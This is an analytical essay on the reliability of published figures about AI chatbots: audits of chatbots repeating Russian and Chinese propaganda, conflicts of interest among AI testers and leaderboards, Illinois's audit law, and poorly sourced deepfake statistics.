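Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the grooming theory on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 through the web pages that ordinary users see. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Three more asked about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five asked about obscure claims that only pro-Kremlin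 sources had carried, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

The researchers gave each chatbot every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 responses. Only 21, or 5 percent, supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four responses, or 8 percent, cited Pravda sites, but only four of these used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, ten presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly warned that Pravda was a source of disinformation.

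These percentages are less precise than 416 responses would suggest, because most of the responses are repeats. For three of the chatbots, answers to the same prompt differed on whether they supported the claim only 3 to 4 percent of the time. All 34 Pravda citations came from five chatbot-prompt pairs, four of which involved Copilot. A different set of 13 prompts could easily have produced no Pravda citations, or twice as many.

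### Why the results differ

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions and told the chatbots to begin with "yes" or "no". Not all the prompts they took from NewsGuard kept their original wording. "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" became "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which doesn't assume that he banned it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that false assumptions in a prompt can steer chatbots toward unreliable answers. A later audit of six chatbots, described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

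The two results are even arithmetically compatible. If NewsGuard's chatbots had failed on 5 percent of the innocent prompts, they would have needed to fail on about 48 percent of the leading and malign ones to reach the same total. That rate is quite plausible, given that six out of ten chatbots failed on the Truth Social question.

Scoring accounts for some of the difference too. Alyukov and colleagues counted only responses that confirmed the false claim. Twenty other responses cited Pravda but described conflicting reports or called the claim unverified. If NewsGuard's analysts had graded all 20 as misinformation, the rate would have risen from 5 to about 10 percent. Counting cautious responses that didn't cite Pravda could have raised it further.

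The second test left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, but this probably mattered less. NewsGuard published scores by name after a general audit in August 2025, and news reports from Mezha, Notebookcheck and Euronews (2025) give seven of these scores, from 10 percent for Claude to 57 percent for Inflection's Pi. Since the average for all ten was 35 percent, the other three (Copilot, Grok and You.com) must have averaged about 34. If Copilot and Grok were both close to that, the four chatbots that Alyukov's team used would have averaged about 31 percent, not far below the full group. However, some of the chatbots had changed versions by August, which can affect results. In a small side test, Alyukov and colleagues found that Grok-3 supported false claims in 10 percent of responses, while Grok-2 never did in the same country.

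The seven weeks between the tests may also have improved the chatbots' results. NewsGuard's report debunked several of the claims, and press coverage of the report added reliable pages for chatbots to find. Companies also had time to block Pravda sites. When NewsGuard tested again in May, some chatbots had stopped citing the network, according to Sadeghi, but they still repeated Russian claims from other sources. Debunking a claim doesn't always fix the problem quickly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

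Alyukov and colleagues changed the wording, the scoring, most of the claims, the set of chatbots and the date all at once, so their study was not a rerun and can't show that NewsGuard miscounted. Checking the count would require grading the original 450 responses again. Their test does show that 33 percent was not a stable property of chatbots, so it would be misleading to quote it as the general rate at which they repeat Russian propaganda.

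The researchers overstate one of their criticisms of NewsGuard. They write that it conflated false claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation, but under NewsGuard's published rules, a response that classifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk. The rules do have a narrower fault, which is that they don't distinguish between repeating a claim confidently and repeating it cautiously.

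The two sides also disagree less about the cause than their headlines suggest. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They used only three prompts about well-known claims, and none led to a Pravda citation. Sadeghi accepts that data voids matter and argues that propagandists exploit them. Both explanations can be true, since a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill some gaps whether or not it means to. Later research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others supports the idea that reliable coverage helps. Models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of the rest.

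### NewsGuard's reply

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers critics who got different results. The company argues that a replication weeks or months later will probably differ because new reporting appears, companies update their models, and a user's location, language, subscription or earlier conversations can affect the response. It sees such differences as evidence of how chatbots change, not that its audit was flawed. It calls leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some people approach chatbots with false assumptions or bad intentions.

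The point about timing is fair and applies to Alyukov's test. But NewsGuard also says it tests claims in the month they are spreading, which fits its regular audits better than the Pravda report, whose claims dated from April 2022 to February 2025. The timing argument also makes the original figure very hard to challenge, because almost any later result could be attributed to changes in the chatbots. NewsGuard could address this by releasing the full responses for others to grade, or by having an outside team run the same prompts on the same day.

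NewsGuard has given researchers what it describes as "fresher false narratives and prompts" on request. Researchers can use these to repeat its method on new claims, but not to rerun the Pravda test.

### NPR's test with NewsGuard

NPR's test, published in August 2026, was a partial replication of this kind. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. Researchers from both organizations wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and used no malign prompts. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, while NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. NPR graded the results against NewsGuard's fact-checks. NewsGuard was too closely involved for the test to count as independent, but it didn't grade the responses.

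NPR checked whether each chatbot response started with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, whether it analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and any other counted as "muddled." The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they failed to challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 responses, or 7 percent, which leaves roughly 33 muddled responses. The failure rate was therefore 7 percent, or about 25 percent if muddled responses count as failures.

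One of the muddled responses, from Meta AI, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation didn't appear until the sixth paragraph. The response would probably count as misinformation under NewsGuard's rules.

With that stricter scoring, NPR's result looks much like NewsGuard's. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots, which repeated 24 percent of the pro-China claims tested when asked innocent or leading questions in English. The claims and some of the chatbots were different, so the close match may be partly luck. Despite the similar rates, NPR's headline was that chatbots "did surprisingly well", while NewsGuard presented its result as a serious problem.

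NPR's most useful addition was a comparison with search engines, which people often use when they don't ask a chatbot. The first page of search results failed 18 times out of 120, or 15 percent, compared with 7 percent for the chatbots. NPR counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link uncritically repeated the false claim, so a page with nine false stories and one accurate article would pass. The rule for chatbots was also lenient, and all the questions concerned the same 15 narratives, so the chatbots' advantage could be smaller or larger in another test.

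AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. They debunked most of the narratives overall, but Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many "failed" responses still gave useful context and links. The questions' rarity does limit how well the percentages apply to ordinary searches. It matters less for comparing chatbots with search engines, because both were tested on the same questions.

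### Thirty responses per chatbot

NewsGuard's regular audits have a smaller sample for each chatbot than the Pravda report. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims and write an innocent, a leading and a malign prompt for each, which gives 30 responses per chatbot. If ten of the 30 repeat a false claim, the score is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 50 percent.

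That is the best case, because it treats the results from the three prompts about each claim as independent. If results for the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 responses are equivalent to 15 independent ones under Kish's formula, and the margin grows to about 24 points.

Large differences between chatbots can still be real. In August 2025, Pi gave 17 false responses (57 percent) and Claude gave three (10 percent), a gap too big to dismiss as chance. Comparisons between the chatbots are also more reliable than their separate margins of error suggest, because all of them were tested on the same claims. But ChatGPT's 40 percent and Mistral's 37 percent differ by only one response. Notebookcheck reported that Gemini's rate had "more than doubled" in a year, from about 7 to 17 percent, which is a rise from two false responses to five.

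The average for all chatbots is based on about 300 responses, but these still cover only ten claims, which change with each audit. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the responses, so one that fools every chatbot can add ten percentage points to the average. In June 2025, six of 11 chatbots responded to one prompt by wrongly confirming that a Chinese cargo plane had flown into Iran during its war with Israel. Talbot and Olson (2025) note in *AI False Claims Monitor* that two established news outlets had also spread the story. The chatbots would have had an easier audit in a month without such a story, even if they hadn't improved.

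### What to do with non-responses

A chatbot that declines to answer neither spreads nor corrects a false claim. NewsGuard has published figures both with and without these non-responses. The last column below excludes them from the total to show how often the chatbots were wrong when they answered.

| Audit | False claim repeated | Non-response | Both combined | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
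| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% | 26% |
| Pravda report, March 2025 | 34% | 18% | 52% | 41% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 40% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) takes its title from the rise in the share of false answers from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the chatbots stopped refusing to answer, which produced more correct answers as well as more false ones. The share of false claims they debunked rose from 51 to 65 percent, and the combined rate of false answers and refusals fell from 49 to 35 percent. When refusals are excluded, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent, which is well short of doubling.

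NewsGuard disclosed all of this, but its wording could mislead. In its June and July reports, "fail rate" meant false claims plus non-responses. In a September press release, NewsGuard (2025) announced that the "average fail rate doubles", but only the rate of false claims had doubled. By the earlier definition, the fail rate had dropped by 14 points. The choice of month also mattered, because a year-on-year comparison using July's 20 percent, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), would have shown hardly any change from the 18 percent of August 2024.

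NewsGuard has since changed its headline measure again. In its July 2026 audit of pro-China claims, it left the malign prompts out of its main percentages and reported only what it calls typical user prompts. This is a better guide to what ordinary people might see, but it leaves just 20 responses per chatbot in each language. NewsGuard described Meta AI as 2.5 times likelier to spread a false claim in Mandarin than in English, a difference of five false responses to two. The following month, NewsGuard's headline figure was that Chinese chatbots "failed to debunk" a claim in 53 percent of cases, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). That phrase can include non-responses. The July audit's figure for all chatbots in Mandarin was 33 percent, the same as in the Pravda report, but the Pravda figure included malign prompts.

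## Does it matter who pays for the test?

NewsGuard publishes failure rates for AI companies' chatbots and also sells data and testing services to AI companies. This gives it a financial interest in the results, though that doesn't make its counts wrong. Research on pollution and medicine shows that such interests can change results a great deal. The direction of the change depends on what the tester sells and to whom.

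### Four conflicts of interest

| Conflict | Likely effect on the figure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own product | Accuracy looks higher | GPTZero's paper on its own detector |
| Measuring a problem one sells the remedy for | The problem looks bigger | Cisco's jailbreaking tests |
| Grading rivals | Rivals look worse | Pangram's error rate for Originality.ai |
| Taking payment from the company tested | The report finds fewer faults | A laboratory certifying its client's detector |

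A company that sells protection against chatbot failures benefits from a high failure rate, while an auditor that wants the chatbot's maker to hire it again benefits from a low one. Knowing that "industry" paid for a test is therefore not enough. A figure that goes against the tester's interest deserves extra trust. For example, when OpenAI reported that its own classifier caught only 26 percent of AI-written text, nobody had reason to suspect it of exaggerating the classifier's failures.

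These pressures can skew results even when no one is dishonest. Testers choose the prompts, the comparison models and the rules for counting failures, and there is usually more than one defensible option for each. A tester who picks the more profitable option each time can produce a misleading figure even if all the numbers behind it are accurate.

### What NewsGuard sells

NewsGuard offers AI companies "bespoke red-teaming" using a method similar to the one in its monthly audits. It also licenses the database of false claims that the audit prompts come from. High published failure rates make these services easier to sell. The company says its red teaming has cut failures "by two thirds or more" in tests so far, but doesn't name the models.

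NewsGuard now also has its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which answers questions about the news using only sources that the company rates as generally reliable. It is free at first, but the company plans to charge its most frequent users. NewsGuard therefore grades its own competitors and uses the grades in its marketing. On the product's page, the company warns that leading AI models spread false claims 35 percent of the time on average.

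That matches the average from the August 2025 audit, which included malign prompts, so it probably exaggerates what ordinary readers would gain by switching. The page gives no score for NewsGuard AI. Scoring it fairly with NewsGuard's usual method would be hard, because the chatbot consults the same catalog of false claims that supplies the audit's prompts. An outside tester would need claims that NewsGuard hadn't yet cataloged.

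Payment could also bias NewsGuard in the opposite direction. If some of the companies it grades are customers, it has a reason to grade them leniently. NewsGuard doesn't name any customers on its page about the audits, so readers can't check whether customers score better. But it has acted against its commercial interest at least once, by leaving malign prompts out of the main percentages in its July 2026 audit.

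### A randomized trial of auditors

The best evidence that payment affects test results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could disqualify them for false reports, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than proper readings would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some of the work.

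Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
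- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad firms with better ones. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

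The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Part of the effect may have come from paying enough to cover the work, so an AI laboratory that already charges a realistic fee might have less room to improve. Pollution is also easier to check than a chatbot's behavior, since a second team can measure the same chemical at the same outlet. A back-check of a chatbot audit would have to regrade the stored responses, or rerun the prompts before the developer changed the model.

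Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But they also cite a study of credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the first agency probably had more business at stake.

### Company-sponsored medical studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on sponsorship in drug and device research. Company-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely than others to find that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had favorable results and half had favorable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64 percent and 67 percent. The reviewers rated the quality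 of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random, so part of the difference could have an innocent explanation, such as companies paying for trials of the products most likely to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often than those of other studies did, which better drugs wouldn't explain.

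The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the bias comes from something these checks don't detect. In AI testing, the choice of comparison model could have the same effect. A checklist of testing methods would probably not have flagged Enkrypt AI's decision to base its headline on o1, the model that gave the largest ratio.

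### HireVue's account of its audit

A paying client can also change the message after the audit is finished. HireVue, whose software scores job applicants' recorded interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it for unfairness in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) found that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this in a press release the following January and said that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case".

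ORCAA had written nearly the opposite, that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The audit covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the ones HireVue designs for individual clients. ORCAA also cautioned that the audit wasn't comprehensive and that it had taken HireVue's word for which improvements the company had made. The press release included none of these cautions.

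HireVue defended itself in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) by pointing out that it had published the report and that its press release had identified the type of assessment. It also said the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most applicants take. HireVue deserves credit for publishing the report, because doing so let critics find the discrepancy. The Markup found that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover such reports.

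ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told the same outlet that companies most often turn the firm down on their lawyers' advice. The lawyers worry that if an audit finds a problem the company can't fix, the company will lose "plausible deniability". If that is typical, the audits that reach the public come mostly from companies that expected to do well, and together they would make the industry look better than it is even if each audit were honest.

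### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, had reported scores below 2 percent for earlier models. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but the public didn't learn this until the day of the announcement, as Fortune (2025) reported.

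Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of the deal with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the questions and the solutions. Epoch AI couldn't reveal OpenAI's involvement without its permission. Epoch AI asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

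OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath came out after a contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. Epoch AI conceded that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

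None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But the company that announced the score also had the answers, and people who read the announcement didn't know that. Epoch AI responded by preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so it could test models independently. It also promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and data access from the start.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

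Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many versions privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

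Picking the highest of several versions' scores can raise a developer's reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true score plus or minus some luck in the voting, and the highest tends to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

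Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the difference between the two scores is noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a developer exploits noise by choosing the best of many scores. Arena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, so the lucky votes gradually lose their influence. It estimated the advantage from choosing the best score at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as votes accumulated.

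Arena also objected to the paper's claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that number came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The objection seems fair. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, so neither number deserves much weight.

But more votes don't remove every advantage, because private testing also shows a developer which version the site's visitors really prefer, and that version will keep winning votes after its release. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will instead tailor models to the tastes of the site's voters. Willison, an independent software developer, criticized Arena's first response for avoiding the issue of developers choosing among unpublished scores.

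The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says any developer may test privately, under a policy it has published since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing privately in the first three months of 2025, and suspect that only some developers knew they could.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Arena has since become a business that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. While still called LMArena, it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026).

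When it started selling evaluations, LMArena promised to treat all models alike. Outsiders can't easily verify this promise, but some of the company's rules are more specific. After the dispute, it said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's April 2026 policy also requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. This stops developers from swapping models, but they can still test many versions and release the best one.

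### Why interested testers are still useful

Ignoring every tester with a conflict of interest would lose a lot of good evidence. Vendors often have material that nobody else has paid to collect. NewsGuard's catalog, for instance, contains 64,000 examples of false claims, each of which a journalist had to check. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before OpenAI provided the money and technical help.

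Competitors may also notice problems that others miss. The investigation of Chatbot Arena began after Cohere's staff noticed that the site was showing visitors one of their models less often than rival models. Cohere's stake in the results is a reason to check the paper's numbers, but the paper might not have been written without it.

Some vendors' figures have also held up in outside tests. Four independent groups supported Pangram's claim that it rarely flags human writing, and the US government's jailbreaking result for DeepSeek was close to Cisco's. Readers can infer from a conflict of interest which way a figure is likely to be wrong, but only another test can show whether it is wrong.

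Nonprofits and academics have interests too. Epoch AI depended on OpenAI's money for FrontierMath and needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Academics benefit when their findings are surprising enough to publish and attract press coverage. Alyukov and colleagues had no competing product to sell, yet they overstated one of their criticisms of NewsGuard.

### Remedies

In a pooled funding scheme, the companies that need testing pay into a common fund, and somebody else hires the testers. A company then can't threaten to take its business elsewhere after a bad report. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their fund themselves, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or a public budget. Assigning testers at random also stops companies from choosing a lenient one, but it requires enough competent firms. In 2021 one auditor told The Markup that only about 10 to 20 reputable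 firms reviewed algorithms.

Duflo and colleagues argue that such measures depend on each other. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the work, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the results. These measures also affect only testers who work for the company being tested, so they wouldn't change Cisco's or NewsGuard's reports, because those companies choose and pay for their own tests.

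Disclosure applies to all four conflicts and takes little effort. In a useful statement, the tester would say what it sells, which of the tested companies are its customers, and who could see the test material beforehand. The statement has to be published with the result, because OpenAI's access to FrontierMath became known only after the 25 percent score had been in the news for weeks. But disclosure doesn't change the tester's incentives, and readers still have to guess how much to adjust the figure.

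Testers can also agree on a contract in advance that lets them publish any result and lets the client point out errors but not block or rewrite the report. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits because clients demanded to review them before release. Wilson et al. (2021) audited the hiring software of pymetrics with the company's cooperation and published both their process and their results. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every private score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

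### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It covers all developers of the most computationally demanding models, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million will need the yearly audits, which begin in 2028. Auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The law doesn't require them to repeat any test of a model, so they could complete an audit without anyone rerunning the tests behind a developer's safety scores.

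Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the payment depend on the findings. The auditor must describe its methods and disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

These rules prohibit the crudest arrangements, but an auditor will still know that it could lose next year's contract over an unwelcome report. The law doesn't provide for random assignment, a central fund or back-checks. In some ways it is weaker than Gujarat's old system, which certified auditors and limited how long they could serve the same plant.

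Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that Illinois has no license or registry for auditors of AI developers and no board to discipline them. The two co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they stand to gain from the new profession they call for, but they describe this gap correctly. They overstate the law when they say it forbids auditors to have research relationships with developers. It forbids a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term. A paid research contract might count as one, while an unpaid collaboration probably wouldn't.

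The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, which gives the public more than most private audits do. But the developer may first remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The state also receives the redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report.

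## When have vendors' figures shaped AI policy?

Governments often quote vendors' figures, but they may do so to support a decision they have already made. A figure shaped a policy only if it appears in the official document or the evidence behind it, officials used it to support a particular choice, and they might have chosen differently without it.

The last condition is the hardest to check because nobody can rerun a decision. Dates help, since a figure can't have caused an earlier decision. It also helps to ask whether the choice would still make sense if the figure were half or twice as large. For example, the House committee that wanted to stop the US government from buying Chinese AI models quoted an 85 percent censorship rate for DeepSeek, but its other concerns would probably have led it to the same recommendation.

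Of the five cases below, only the European Union's comes close to meeting all three conditions.

| Case | Does an official document use the figure? | Did it support a choice? | Might the choice have differed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: eight million deepfakes | Yes | Yes, testing detectors | Probably not |
| UN: 98 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic | Yes | Only in general terms | No sign of it |
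| Grok: one sexualized image a minute | California used a nonprofit's figure instead | The nonprofit's did | Probably not |
| Australia: trial of age checks | Yes | Yes, guidance for platforms | Possibly the guidance, but not the ban |
| EU: 99.9 percent precision on abuse images | Yes | Yes, wider scanning | Quite possibly |

### The UK's eight million deepfakes

The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) is a British government unit that connects police and other public bodies with technology companies. In a February 2025 case study about ACE's work, the UK government wrote that people would share "a projected eight million" deepfakes that year, up from 500,000 in 2023. The trade press noticed at once, and Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* opened with the figure.

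A year later, ministers announced their framework for testing deepfake detectors. The UK government's press release of 5 February 2026 used the same figure of eight million, but now as an estimate of how many deepfakes people had shared in 2025. Two weeks later, the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* omitted the word "estimated" and said that people had shared around eight million deepfakes in 2025, and that the rise had "damaged trust in what we see and hear".

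None of the three documents names a source or describes a count. An actual count of deepfakes during 2025 would probably have differed at least slightly from the projection. The documents also don't say whether the eight million is a British or worldwide total.

News organizations then made the number sound more official. Cyprus Mail and the Australian paper Shepparton News ran the same sentence crediting the estimate to "government figures", which a reader would reasonably take to mean official statistics. *UK leads global fight against deepfake threat*, on the local site West Midlands News, raised the total to "more than eight million". Colman, whose company sells deepfake detection, had already described the projection as a "UK government study", adding that it looked small next to the company's own observations.

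### Where the eight million came from

The 500,000 figure probably came from DeepMedia, a company working on detection tools. A June 2023 Reuters article, which ran in Malaysia's The Star as *Elections colliding with AI boom* (2023), reported DeepMedia's estimate that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide in 2023. The British case study gives the same number for the same year but doesn't mention DeepMedia.

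If that is the source, the starting figure was itself a forecast, made before the year was half over. It also left out still images, while the British press release defines deepfakes as fake "images, videos and audio", so some of the reported growth could come from counting more kinds of material.

The eight million figure appears to come from doubling 500,000 every six months for two years, which gives exactly eight million (500,000 × 2^4). Another vendor's document, Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024 2025*, gives both numbers and describes the growth as "effectively doubling every six months". DeepMedia had already claimed in a 2023 slide presentation, *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection*, that AI-generated content was doubling every three to six months.

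British officials may not have used that presentation, but it shows how much such a projection depends on the assumed growth rate. Doubling 500,000 every six months for two years gives eight million, while doubling it every three months gives 128 million. DeepMedia's growth rate also covered text and images, unlike its forecast of 500,000, and the slide doesn't explain how the rate was measured. The company had a commercial interest in both numbers. In the same slides, it listed five government contracts and predicted that detection would cost at least $1 billion over the next five years.

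The security firm DeepStrike at first looks like a second source for the eight million figure. In *Deepfakes are flooding the web, and anyone can make them*, Lyu cited DeepStrike for the rise from 500,000 to eight million and described it as annual growth "nearing 900%". Lyu is a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, so the figures now had an academic's name attached. Fortune (2025) ran the same article.

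But DeepStrike had only repeated the government's figure. The company's own page, *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2025), now explains that earlier versions reported the British estimate and that some articles had wrongly credited it to DeepStrike. Anyone who cites both sources for the figure is therefore citing one estimate twice.

Khalil also corrects the growth rate. Going from 500,000 to eight million deepfakes in two years means multiplying by four each year, which is annual growth of 300 percent. Annual growth of 900 percent means multiplying by ten each year, which would have produced 50 million deepfakes by 2025. The 900 percent figure is older than the estimate, since CIO Africa's *Top 3 Deepfake Threat Scenarios Users Face In 2023* credited it to the World Economic Forum in 2023. Somebody seems to have attached it to the new numbers without checking the arithmetic. It then appeared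 on the OECD's website, in an AI-generated summary in *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025).

### Did the number change British policy?

The government used the projection of eight million to justify work on detection, but that work had already begun. Officials invited companies to join a Deepfake Detection Challenge in April 2024 (Accelerated Capability Environment, *Unmasking deception*, 2024), ten months before the case study with the projection appeared.

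The ban on creating sexual deepfakes has an even clearer history. The governing party promised it before the 2024 election. In an answer to a member of Parliament on 8 January 2025, a minister described it as a manifesto commitment that the government was already putting into law (UK Parliament, 2025).

The testing framework doesn't depend on the total number of deepfakes shared either, because police would need to know which detectors work whether that number was two million or twenty million. Home Office minister Jess Phillips said in a written answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026), that the framework would let the government and police assess detection tools' performance, robustness and operational value.

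The figure may still have helped officials to win money or ministers' attention, which a public document wouldn't necessarily show. It also filled a gap in the government's own information. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked how many reports of non-consensual sexual deepfakes the police had recorded. In its reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), the Home Office referred to statistics on a broader offence, threatening to share an intimate photograph or film. Police reports would miss victims who never came forward, but ministers would still learn more from them about harm in Britain than from a global projection.

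### "98 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic"

The United Nations' information office for western Europe (UNRIC) published two more figures without a source. According to its *Artificial intelligence*, pornography makes up 98 percent of all deepfake videos online, and deepfake videos were 550 percent more prevalent in 2023 than in 2019, the same growth figure that techUK cites.

The marketing agency Spiralytics credits both figures to Security Hero in its list *70 Deepfake Statistics You Need To Know (2024)* (2024). Security Hero, earlier called Home Security Heroes, was a consumer website that reviewed security and identity-protection products. It reported finding 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023. The 2019 figure, 14,678 videos, came from Deeptrace, a start-up that sold deepfake detection. The later count is 6.53 times the earlier one, an increase of 553 percent.

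The 550 percent figure therefore compares two companies' searches. If the second company looked in more places, it would have found more videos even without any growth. The same list includes a third count, from December 2020, when Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, reported 85,047 videos. Together, the three counts would mean that the number of deepfake videos rose almost sixfold in little more than a year, then by only 13 percent up to 2023. Free AI image tools became widely available in that second period, so it would be very odd if growth had nearly stopped. The counts probably shouldn't be treated as a single trend.

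Soon afterwards, the campaign group My Image, My Choice counted more than 276,000 sexual deepfake videos on the most popular deepfake sites alone, according to Biometric Update. That is nearly three times the total Home Security Heroes had reported for deepfake videos of every kind.

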